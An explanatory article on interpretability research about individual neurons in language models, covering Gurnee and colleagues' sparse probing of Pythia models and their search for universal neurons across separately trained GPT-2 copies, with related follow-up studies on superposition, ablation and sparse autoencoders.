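# Sparse probing and universal neurons: Wes Gurnee and collaborators on whether single neurons are meaningful

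## Neurons, features and the question the two papers ask

Sparse probing and the search for universal neurons are two ways to find individual neurons in a language model that have a clear meaning. Wes Gurnee, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led the papers behind both. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) started from properties of text that people already have names for, such as being in French, and searched for neurons that track them. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared copies of a model trained from different random starting weights and searched for neurons that appear in every copy, without first choosing properties to look for. Both teams found neurons with clear meanings, but neither claimed that all neurons have one, and the 2024 team concluded that the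 single neuron is the wrong thing to study for most of what a network does.

The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a trained network works in terms of its parts. That requires knowing what the parts are. Neurons are the obvious candidate because the network's arithmetic already separates them, and if researchers can interpret them, they can study the model as it stands. If neurons are a poor unit, researchers have to find better ones first, for instance by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activity as a large set of learned features.

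Gurnee began this research under Neel Nanda as a fellow of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and now works at the AI company Anthropic, according to MATS's page *Wes Gurnee*. Nanda and Dimitris Bertsimas, Gurnee's doctoral advisor, are co-authors of both papers. Part of the probing method comes from Bertsimas's earlier work on choosing a few variables out of many. The papers came out in May 2023 and January 2024 and later became two chapters of Gurnee's MIT thesis, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience* (2025).

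### What one neuron computes

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For every token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which is 1,024 numbers long in the model GPT2-medium. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token separately, and they contain about two thirds of the model's parameters. The neurons in question sit inside the MLP layers, each of which computes

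MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the residual stream at one token, after a normalising step. Training sets the weight matrices W_in and W_out and the biases b_in and b_out. The function σ, the nonlinearity, acts on each number in its input separately. The same formula, neuron by neuron, is

a_j = σ(w_in,j · x + b_j)

MLP(x) = a_1 w_out,1 + a_2 w_out,2 + … + a_n w_out,n + b_out

Neuron j has a vector of input weights, w_in,j, which measures how far the residual stream points in one particular direction. Its bias, b_j, shifts the threshold, and the nonlinearity σ turns the total into a single number, the activation a_j. In the models Gurnee's teams studied, σ is the GELU function, σ(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. Strong positive inputs pass through almost unchanged and strong negative ones become nearly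 zero, so an input of 3 gives 2.996 and an input of −3 gives −0.004. The neuron then adds a fixed vector of output weights, w_out,j, to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

An idealised example from the 2023 paper shows why this is useful. Suppose the residual stream has one direction for "Eiffel" and another for "Tower", each with strength 1 when its word is present. A neuron whose input weights add the two strengths, with a bias of −1, gets a total of 1 when both words are present, 0 when only one is, and −1 when neither is. If the neuron then applies a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, it activates only for the full phrase. Its output weights can then add a direction for "in Paris" to the residual stream.

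A neuron's output vector is fixed after training, and only its scale varies with the input. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector (a vector that pushes the model's behaviour one way) with a gate that depends on context. Interpreting a neuron then means finding out which inputs activate it and what its output does downstream. The 2023 paper is mostly about the inputs, while the 2024 paper covers both.

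GPT2-medium has 24 MLP layers of 4,096 neurons each, 98,304 in all. Some researchers use "neuron" for any single number inside a network, but Gurnee and colleagues use it only for the numbers just after the nonlinearity. Their definition excludes the coordinates of the residual stream and the internal vectors of attention layers. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a more recent model whose neurons multiply two readings of the residual stream, one of which acts as a gate. As a result, a neuron in that model can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones.

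The activations a_1 to a_n describe a layer's activity in the *neuron basis*. One can also describe the same activity along other directions, each a weighted mix of neurons. The long debate over neurons is about which description makes sense to people.

### Features, and four terms that are easy to confuse

In the 2023 paper's working definition, a *feature* is a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as the text being in French or a verb being in the past tense. Gurnee and his co-authors acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), for example, applies the word to directions in a layer's activity. A common hypothesis, that a network represents each property of the input as a direction, links the two uses. Directions are convenient because a network mostly multiplies and adds, so a later layer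 can recover the strength of a feature with one weighted sum.

It matters which properties one looks for. Gurnee and colleagues describe a network that other researchers had trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Those researchers could recover the state of the board only with nonlinear classifiers, which looked like a counterexample to the direction hypothesis. Nanda then found that linear classifiers work if they are trained to detect whether a square belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white.

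A *monosemantic* neuron activates for exactly one feature, while a *polysemantic* neuron activates for several unrelated ones. The stock example of the second kind is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues describe another, in a small language model, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many cases are less clear. A neuron that activates for knives, forks and spoons is presumably a cutlery neuron, and one that activates for dice and poetry is presumably a mixture, but nobody has a formal test for where shared meaning stops. Tigges and colleagues point out that the label can depend on what one counts as a single concept. Proving that a neuron is monosemantic would also require ruling out every rare feature that might activate it somewhere in billions of tokens of text,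 and the 2023 team says it cannot do this even for its best examples.

A feature has a *distributed representation* when the network represents it with a combination of neurons. The combination might consist of two to five neurons, a tenth of the layer, or the whole layer.

*Superposition* means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions for those features cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some must overlap.

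A layer of two neurons can show how these ideas differ. Suppose French text drives the neurons to activations of (2, 1) and Python code drives them to (1, 2). Both neurons are polysemantic, and both features have distributed representations, but there is no superposition because two features fit in two dimensions. A later layer can compute the strength of French exactly, as (2a_1 − a_2)/3, and the strength of Python as (2a_2 − a_1)/3. If a third feature, legal prose, drives the neurons to (1, 1), three features share two dimensions and the formulas no longer work. Legal prose at strength 3 produces (3, 3), which is also what French and Python produce together at strength 1 each. A later layer cannot distinguish the two cases from these activations alone, a problem called *interference*.

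One can establish polysemanticity by looking at a single neuron, and a distributed representation by looking at a single feature, so Gurnee and colleagues call both notions local. Superposition is global, because showing it conclusively requires finding more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. A layer in superposition must have some polysemantic neurons, since it has too few neurons to give each feature its own. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. It may only reflect the French and Python arrangement, in which the layer has enough dimensions for every feature, but the features lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

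The 2023 paper also distinguishes these terms with a toy case of 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The layer represents 200 features with 100 neurons, so it is in superposition and every neuron is polysemantic. Yet no feature has a distributed representation, since each depends on only one neuron. This works because a text is almost never both Python and a romance novel. The residual stream may already carry information about which it is, and later layers can use that to determine which feature an active neuron represents. One could object that the feature is then really a combination of the neuron and the context, as the paper acknowledges. If a researcher studied these neurons one at a time and tested them only on code, all 100 would appear monosemantic.

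Bricken and colleagues add an example in which the training objective causes polysemanticity without superposition. Their example has a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can assign all its probability to the correct token a quarter of the time and otherwise splits it evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for both. Unlike in the Python and romance case, nothing else in the network distinguishes A from B.

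### Reasons to expect alignment, and reasons to doubt it

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) opens with an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve. The nonlinearity in MLP layers is a reason to expect something like this there.

If we rotated all the axes of the residual stream and rotated the weights of every layer to match, the model would make the same predictions, although each coordinate would now stand for something else. So, apart from some quirks of the training algorithm, there is no reason for any one coordinate to be meaningful. This doesn't work inside the MLP, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating before it gives a different result from rotating after it. For example, a ReLU turns the input (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees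 gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the input first gives about (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The neurons' own axes are therefore special, and researchers call such a set of axes a *privileged basis*.

An axis can be special without being meaningful, so the argument needs a second step. Each neuron has its own threshold. If a feature has a neuron to itself, other features don't affect whether it passes the threshold, and the bias can screen out weak evidence for it. When two features share a neuron, the strength of one affects how much of the other gets through. All else equal, training should therefore give separate features separate neurons. This is a reason to study neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that each one will represent a single feature.

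One neuron per feature looks impossible because there are so many features. Gurnee and colleagues give the names of people as an example. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has about 5 million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that. A name spans at least two tokens, so recognising it takes a nonlinear step that combines them, much as in the Eiffel Tower example. Common phrases, facts and every other recurring pattern in internet text add many more features.

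Sharing dimensions also does little harm when features are rare. If two unrelated features each occur on one token in a thousand, they coincide on one token in a million. As features become rarer, the benefit of representing them falls in proportion to their frequency, while the harm from such collisions falls with the square of that frequency. In toy models, the most important features get their own dimensions and the many rare ones share. In 2023, Gurnee and his collaborators investigated whether full language models show the same pattern.

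The residual stream may also be in superposition, but that is a separate question from whether neurons are. Superposition in the residual stream stores features that the network has already computed. Among neurons, it would mean computing more features than there are neurons, which is harder because the nonlinearity adds interference of its own. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts something like superposition in the residual stream but rejects it for neurons, partly because the residual stream needs compression much more.

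### What each team set out to learn

The 2023 paper covers seven models from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI trained on a large public collection of text called the Pile. The smallest has 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. The team chose more than 100 features in ten categories, including programming languages, parts of speech, two-word phrases such as "social security" and the occupations of famous people. They wanted to know how few neurons are enough to detect each feature, and whether that number changes as models grow. To find out, they used k-sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that may use at most k neurons.

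Probing can find only the features that researchers choose to look for, but the method in the 2024 paper needs no list of features. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied five separately trained copies each of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, with supporting experiments on Pythia models. They tested whether a neuron in one copy has a counterpart in the others that activates on the same inputs. The test built on a 2020 conjecture by Chris Olah and colleagues that different networks tend to learn the same features. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that a neuron that recurs across training runs is more likely to be monosemantic, so counting such neurons might give a rough idea of how many are meaningful on their own. They kept the architecture and training data the same across copies to make matches as likely as possible, but only a few per cent of neurons passed the test.

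## How sparse probing finds the neurons for a chosen feature

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's internal activity. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so a good score shows only that the information is somewhere in that layer. A k-sparse probe can use at most k neurons, and if it does well with k = 1, there is a single neuron worth studying. Gurnee and colleagues trained k-sparse probes separately for each feature, layer and Pythia model.

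### From labelled text to a score

The method starts with labelled text, which the team gathered into ten collections. For natural languages, they used parliamentary proceedings in nine languages. For programming languages, they took source files from GitHub and kept those whose language a detection program identified with over 90% confidence. For facts about people, they searched the Pile for names that appear in Wikidata, a public database, and labelled each name with details such as the person's occupation and sex. The collections also cover grammar, capitalisation, LaTeX markup and the source of a document. The team turned every category into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is in French.

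Negative examples, those without the feature, matter as much as positive ones. Suppose a researcher wants to find a neuron for politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political will distinguish politicians from the other examples as well as a neuron specific to politicians. If the negative examples are random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will do nearly as well, because few random words refer to people.

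Next, the team ran the model on the text and recorded the neurons' activations. For a property of single tokens, such as being a verb, each labelled token was one example. For a property of a whole passage, they averaged each neuron's activation over the passage. Averaging loses detail, so a neuron that activates only on French nouns can look much like one that activates on all French words.

They then chose k neurons and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the feature is present as

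p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + β_1 a_1 + … + β_k a_k))

Here a_1 to a_k are the activations of the chosen neurons, and the constant c and the weights β_1 to β_k are learned in training. With k = 1, the probe is just a cutoff on one neuron's activation.

Finally, they scored the probe on held-out text. If TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases, then

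precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is close to 1 only if precision and recall are both high. When they differ, the difference helps show what the neuron responds to. Two neurons that don't match standard grammatical categories are examples. One, found by probing the largest model for passive verbs, has high recall but low precision because it activates on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. The other, found by probing for verbs in general, has high precision but low recall because it responds more to infinitives and doesn't respond to passive verbs.

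### Choosing the neurons

The hard step is choosing which k neurons to use. A layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons, so there are more than 10^21 possible sets of eight.

The simplest approach is mean-difference ranking. Each neuron gets the score

s_j = (average activation of neuron j with the feature) − (average activation without it)

and the k neurons with the largest differences go into the probe. This takes a fraction of a second, but it judges neurons one at a time. If the top two activate on the same French words, the second adds little, and a lower-ranked neuron that covers other words might be more useful.

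With adaptive thresholding, the team evaluated neurons together. They trained a probe on many neurons, dropped the ones with the smallest weights, retrained on the rest and repeated. One run gives probes for many values of k, the number of neurons in the probe, so they used this method to study the effect of model size.

Optimal sparse probing, which builds on Bertsimas's earlier work, treats the choice as a single optimisation problem:

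minimise Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i(w · a_i + c)) + λ‖w‖², with at most k non-zero entries in w

Here a_i is the vector of activations on example i, and y_i is 1 if the example has the feature and −1 if it doesn't. Each term in the sum is zero when the probe classifies an example correctly by a large enough margin, and grows as the example moves towards the wrong side. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The solver tries one set of neurons, uses the result to calculate a lower limit on the loss of the other sets, and keeps adding limits in this way until they prove that no untried set would do better.

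The team compared these methods with others, including L1 regression. L1 regression trains a probe on all the candidate neurons with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, then keeps the k neurons with the largest weights. The scores are averages over models and features, using the best layer for each.

| Method | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 8 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
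| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| L1 regression | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.80 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.03 |

Mean difference ranks neurons crudely, but well enough to find candidates. At k = 8, the optimal method scores only about one point higher and takes about 180 times as long. It scores slightly below L1 regression, which can happen because its guarantee covers only the training loss for a given λ, not F1 on new text. The team also ran the solver on just 50 neurons that mean difference had already picked out, with a one-minute limit that it often reached.

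Eight random neurons reach a surprisingly high score of 0.755, so a respectable score from a few neurons is weak evidence that those neurons are special.

### Context neurons and what happens without them

The clearest single-neuron results came from features that describe a whole passage. The team found neurons that activate almost exclusively on French text, on code in the language Go, or on US patent documents. They had found these neurons using averaged activations, so they then recorded the activation on every token, which ruled out the possibility that the French neuron responds only to nouns. In the 1-billion-parameter model, one neuron activates on "return", a keyword in many programming languages, only when the code is in Go. Such neurons may help the model distinguish identical tokens that have different uses. They don't always match human categories. Many of the code neurons are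 inactive inside code comments, and the French neuron activates on French names in other languages' text.

A probe finds only a correlation, so the model might not use the neuron at all. To check, the team ablated individual neurons, fixing their activation at zero, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. These results may not be directly comparable, because Gurnee and colleagues do not specify whether the second neuron responds to French, and the context neurons they show from the larger model respond to document sources such as patents. A smaller effect is unsurprising anyway, because the larger model has 43 times as many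 neurons.

In the follow-up paper *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023), Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, including Gurnee and Nanda, studied how later layers use a neuron for German. They found late-layer neurons that recognise and continue token sequences common in German, but only when the German neuron is active. They also found evidence that many context neurons form early in training and that the model later unlearns them, so which neurons a probe finds depends partly on when training stopped.

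### What changed with model size

To study the effect of model size, the team reduced k from 256 to 1 in each model and measured how quickly the scores fell. On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons, but the pattern varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people depended on fewer neurons as models grew. The number hardly changed for parts of speech or compound words such as "social security". For some of the simplest features of plain text, the smallest models used the fewest neurons.

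Gurnee and colleagues suggest that two things happen as models grow. Larger models can learn rarer features, some of which get their own neuron only once the model is big enough. A feature that had one neuron in a small model may also split into several features. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and words capitalized for emphasis online. A probe for capital letters then needs more neurons in the large model, although each has a more precise meaning.

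Feature splitting makes it harder to interpret a feature that needs several neurons. Polysemantic neurons might represent the feature jointly, or it might be a union of narrower features with one neuron each. The athlete feature was a union. The team found separate neurons for different sports, and only one of them activated for any given athlete. They then computed each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary. Most of the neurons responded to anything about their sport, but the ice hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

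That check fails when a feature is a combination of others. A model could represent living female footballers with three neurons, one for being alive, one for being female and one for football. A probe for the combination would score badly with one neuron and well with three, just as it would if several polysemantic neurons together represented the feature.

### How a high score can mislead

F1 depends on how common the feature is in the test data. Suppose a neuron activates on 95% of tokens that have a feature and 1% of tokens that don't. On a balanced test set with 1,000 tokens of each kind, it makes 950 correct detections and 10 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.97. But if the feature occurs once in every 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, then in a million tokens the neuron detects 950 of the 1,000 cases and also activates on 9,990 of the other 999,000 tokens. Its precision is 950/10,940, or about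 9%, and its F1 is only 0.16. Someone who saw only the balanced test would wrongly think that the neuron responds mostly to the feature in ordinary text.

When the team probed for the titles of academic papers, one neuron had an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw text. The rest were section titles. This was a mild case because both are kinds of title. A polysemantic neuron's remaining activations could be for anything, and a dataset built around one feature may contain no examples of them.

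### Features without a neuron of their own

The team suspected there might be a "falsehood" neuron. They probed for it with a dataset of factual sentences with true and false endings, but probes using small sets of neurons did poorly. Accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues think even this probe probably detected some sign of an unexpected ending rather than falsehood itself. Prefixes and suffixes also had no sparse representation, perhaps because a token's initial vector already contains that information.

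Probes found neurons that track a person's sex or occupation, or whether the person is alive. But when the team ablated individual neurons and prompted the model to classify people, its answers got only slightly worse. An earlier layer may already have computed the fact, with the neuron only responding to it, or other neurons may serve the same function.

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later found a sparse signal for something close to falsehood. The team sampled models' answers to trivia questions and trained L1-regularised probes to predict which answers were wrong. The probes selected less than 0.1% of each model's neurons, or about 35 in Gemma 3 4B. Across six models, they classified 70% to 84% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 56% to 68% for probes on equally many random neurons. They mostly worked on other kinds of question too, although for one model the accuracy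 on questions about invented things was 43%, worse than with random neurons. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because Gao's team predicted errors in the models' own answers, while Gurnee's looked for a response to false sentences supplied by the researchers.

These may not be the only neurons that can be used to predict wrong answers. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with a modified procedure on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Their probes, with two to nine neurons each, again beat chance, though only narrowly on one dataset. But when they resampled the training data for Gemma 3 4B, the selected neurons changed. The average overlap between two selections, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set, was between 0.45 and 0.69. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation stronger than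 0.7 with some neuron the probe had left out, but close matches are easy to find among 348,160 neurons, so this is weaker evidence than the changing selections. L1 regression tends to pick one member of a correlated group more or less arbitrarily, and Gurnee and colleagues had warned that sparse probes can miss important neurons that duplicate others.

### Would an untrained network pass the same test?

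Probes can also succeed on networks that have learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) draw a comparison with a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to photographs of people. They trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the language model BERT and 100 copies of it with randomised weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing, but none beat the probes on the random copies by a statistically significant margin. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers beat the random copies by such a margin. Much of the information is in the words themselves, and enough of it remains after passing through random layers for a probe to recover it.

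These probes used whole layers, so the result doesn't transfer directly to single neurons, but a high score for a French neuron is open to the same objection. French text uses different tokens from English text, so an untrained network with thousands of neurons may well have a few whose average activation is higher on French. Testing on held-out text protects against flukes in the training sample, but not against this. The comparison with random neurons doesn't help either, because the best of several thousand neurons should beat a random one in an untrained network too. The team also compared neurons with random directions, but in trained models.

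Ablation better answers the objection that probes might find similar neurons in an untrained network. An untrained network can't predict French, so silencing one of its neurons wouldn't make it selectively worse at French. The team also used some neurons' output weights to calculate which next tokens they make more likely. Neurons that activate at the end of a sentence raise the probability of most capitalised tokens and lower that of most lower-case ones, a pattern there is no reason to expect from random weights. The objection is stronger for the neurons for facts about people, since ablating those did little. Running the same probes on untrained Pythia models would test it directly, but Gurnee and colleagues report no such comparison.

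In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and randomised Pythia models, though they studied sparse autoencoder features rather than single neurons. They had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted where the feature activates. The scores were similar for trained and randomised networks in many settings, but the features differed. In randomised networks they tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while in trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. By that standard, a neuron that responds to "return" only in Go code is better evidence of learning than one that merely scores well at identifying French from activations averaged over a text.

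### Sparse probing as a test of autoencoders

Researchers have since applied sparse probing to sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder's learned features correspond to real concepts, a few of them should be enough to detect a concept, perhaps more reliably than other methods can. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, with Nanda as senior author, tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They ranked the learned features by mean difference, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the results with those of five standard methods, including ordinary logistic regression, that worked directly on the residual stream.

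For each dataset, they picked the best method on validation data and checked whether including autoencoder probes among the options improved the test score. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered average performance. The probes gave no consistent advantage when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels contained errors. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One learned feature could identify English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 where 0.5 is chance, but the score dropped to 0.64 when the team translated the phrase into French.

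This result weakens the case that autoencoders provide better units for detecting concepts. But it isn't evidence for neurons, because the baselines used the whole residual stream rather than a few neurons.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raised a problem with the test. They trained autoencoders but kept the input weights, which largely determine what activates each learned feature, at their random starting values. In one comparison, the best single feature from such an autoencoder detected concepts with an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for a fully trained one and 0.50 for guessing. Among tens of thousands of candidates, some will match a concept by chance. The same concern applies to a one-neuron probe on the largest Pythia model, because the probe chooses from 16,384 neurons in each layer.

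## Neurons that recur across separately trained models

The search for universal neurons compares models trained from different random weights. Accidents of training, such as which unrelated features end up sharing a neuron, should differ between these models. If a neuron with the same behaviour appears in all of them, the data or the architecture presumably favours it. Gurnee and colleagues expected such neurons to be easier to interpret. Recurrence suggests that a neuron is interpretable but doesn't prove it, because training could also favour the same mixture of features every time.

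### Matching neurons between models

The five copies of GPT2-medium, a to e, differ only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights. The team ran them on the same 100 million tokens from the Pile and compared every neuron in model a with every neuron in the other four, whatever its layer. That makes about 9.7 billion comparisons per pair of models. Each comparison was a Pearson correlation:

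ρ(i, j) = average[(a_i − μ_i)(a_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

Here a_i is neuron i's activation on a token, and μ_i and σ_i are its mean and standard deviation over all tokens. A correlation of 1 means the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

The best of 98,304 candidates will look fairly good by luck, so the team needed a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer by a matrix of random numbers, which roughly amounts to rotating the layer's axes. Each new coordinate is a random mix of all the neurons in the layer. If neuron i matches one of these mixes as well as it matches any real neuron, the other model may contain the same information, but its neurons are no better a place to look for it than arbitrary directions are. The *excess correlation* of neuron i is the gap between the two, averaged over models:

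excess(i) = average over m = b, c, d, e of [max_j ρ(i, j) − max_r ρ(i, r)]

where j runs over the neurons of model m and r over its random mixes. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron *universal* if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four other models have correlations of 0.82, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76, for an average of 0.79. The best random mixes reach 0.22, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19, for an average of 0.205. The excess correlation is the difference, 0.585, which is above the threshold, so the neuron counts as universal. A neuron with the same baseline and best matches averaging 0.65 would have an excess of 0.445 and miss the threshold, even though the other models clearly contain similar neurons.

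### How many neurons are universal

In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons qualified as universal. The team reports this as 1.23%, although the correct figure is 1.27%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. GPT2-small has 36,864 neurons, so about 1,530 of them were universal, more than in GPT2-medium. Neurons with a close match in one model usually had one in all four, and the matches tended to be at a similar depth.

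It isn't clear why GPT2-small stands out. Universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but Pythia-160M is the same size as GPT2-small and has a lower share of them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, suggest that the measure could be responsible. If the best random mix improves faster with model size than the best real match does, the excess correlation falls even when the neurons match equally well. To check this, they propose using the same baseline for all model sizes. This size effect can't fully explain the differences here, though, since GPT2-medium and Pythia-160M had almost identical baseline distributions in the 2024 data.

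The estimate that 1–5% of neurons are universal depends a great deal on the threshold of 0.5, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tried three thresholds on GPT-2 Small in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.33% of neurons passed at 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6.

The method also compares neurons one pair at a time, so it misses features that another model spreads over several neurons. Suppose a neuron in model a tracks a single feature, and model b has four neurons that each mix this feature with three other independent signals of equal strength. The feature accounts for a quarter of each mixed neuron's variance, so each one's correlation with the neuron in model a is √(1/4) = 0.5. Subtracting a baseline of 0.2 leaves 0.3, well short of the threshold. But model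 b can still recover the feature exactly if the other signals cancel when it adds the four neurons together. Models can therefore learn much the same features even when few of their neurons are universal.

Researchers designed sparse autoencoders to find better units than neurons, but many of the features they learn also fail to recur across training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds. Each autoencoder learned 131,000 features, and only about 30% were shared. This result isn't directly comparable with those for neurons, because only the autoencoder changed between runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that fail to recur still reflect a small set of dimensions that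 does recur, which different autoencoders divide up differently. They also found that the recurring features carry most of the information that matters for the model's predictions.

### What universal neurons respond to

Universal neurons differ statistically from other neurons in the same layer. They tend to have large weights, which suggests that they are useful, because training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They also have strongly negative biases, so only unusually strong inputs activate them. Their activations are close to zero most of the time, with occasional large spikes. The inputs to other neurons, before the nonlinearity, roughly follow a bell curve.

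One would expect a monosemantic neuron to spike rarely, since it activates only when its feature is present. But the measure, Pearson correlation, may also favour neurons with rare spikes, because it gives most weight to values far from the mean. Two neurons that share a few large spikes can correlate strongly even if all their other activations differ.

To sort universal neurons into families, the team read through many of them and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example according to whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the neuron's variance the label explains:

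1 − [(1 − β) σ²_no + β σ²_yes] / σ²

Here β is the share of tokens labelled yes, σ² is the neuron's overall variance, and σ²_yes and σ²_no are its variances within the two groups. If a neuron has a variance of 4 overall but 0.4 within each group, the label explains 90% of that variance.

The most common family is *unigram* neurons, which activate for one particular word or piece of a word and appear mostly in the first two layers. Some distinguish between uses of the same string, such as "an" as a word and "an" at the start of "anagram". *Alphabet* neurons, a subfamily, respond most to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. The team found universal ones for 18 of the 26 letters. *Previous-token* neurons respond to what the preceding token is, for example a comma, and are most common in layers 4 to 6 (counting from 0). *Position* neurons respond to how far into the text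 a token is, regardless of which token it is.

Unigram and position neurons are a little puzzling, since the model starts with a vector for each token and each position and could store the same information in those vectors. Gurnee and colleagues think the neurons in early layers extend these vectors, which have limited room.

*Syntax* neurons respond to grammatical properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and occur throughout the network. *Semantic* neurons respond to topics and places, with separate neurons for Canada, Japan and Latin America. They include context neurons like those found with sparse probing. Semantic neurons are the hardest family to test for automatically, so the team probably missed many. The team inspected only neurons above the threshold, so it could not tell how much easier these are to interpret than the rest.

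Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. The team counted 105 that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. They considered several explanations, since one neuron with larger output weights could apparently do the same job. Weight decay penalises squared weights, so two output vectors of length 1 are penalised less than one of length 2. Dropout, which randomly zeroes values during training, encourages redundancy, although in these models it acted on the MLP layer's output rather than on single neurons. Some duplicates might be left over from earlier in training. Others might respond to the same common features but different rare ones, in which case they are polysemantic and only look alike. Or the duplicates might have different errors, so that averaging the neurons gives a better estimate.

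The team compared weights and found very few literal copies, which they took as support for the last two explanations. Those explanations have quite different implications. If near-duplicates differ on rare features, some universal neurons aren't monosemantic.

### Neurons that promote or suppress tokens

The other half of the 2024 paper starts from each neuron's output weights, w_out. After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities proportional to e^logit. The product W_U w_out therefore approximates how much a neuron adds to each token's logit per unit of activation.

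For most tokens this number is usually small, and its distribution over the vocabulary shows what the neuron does. A *prediction* neuron strongly raises the logits of a few related tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A *suppression* neuron strongly lowers the logits of a few tokens, such as those that contain an opening bracket. A *partition* neuron splits the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest. Almost all universal neurons in the later layers are one of these types.

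Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through GPT2-medium, but near the very end suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. All five seeds and five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters show this pattern. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found the same pattern in 11 models from three families, with prediction neurons peaking about 85% of the way through. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) extends the count to models that run the same block of layers several times. In most of them, both types are mainly in the final layers, which run only once.

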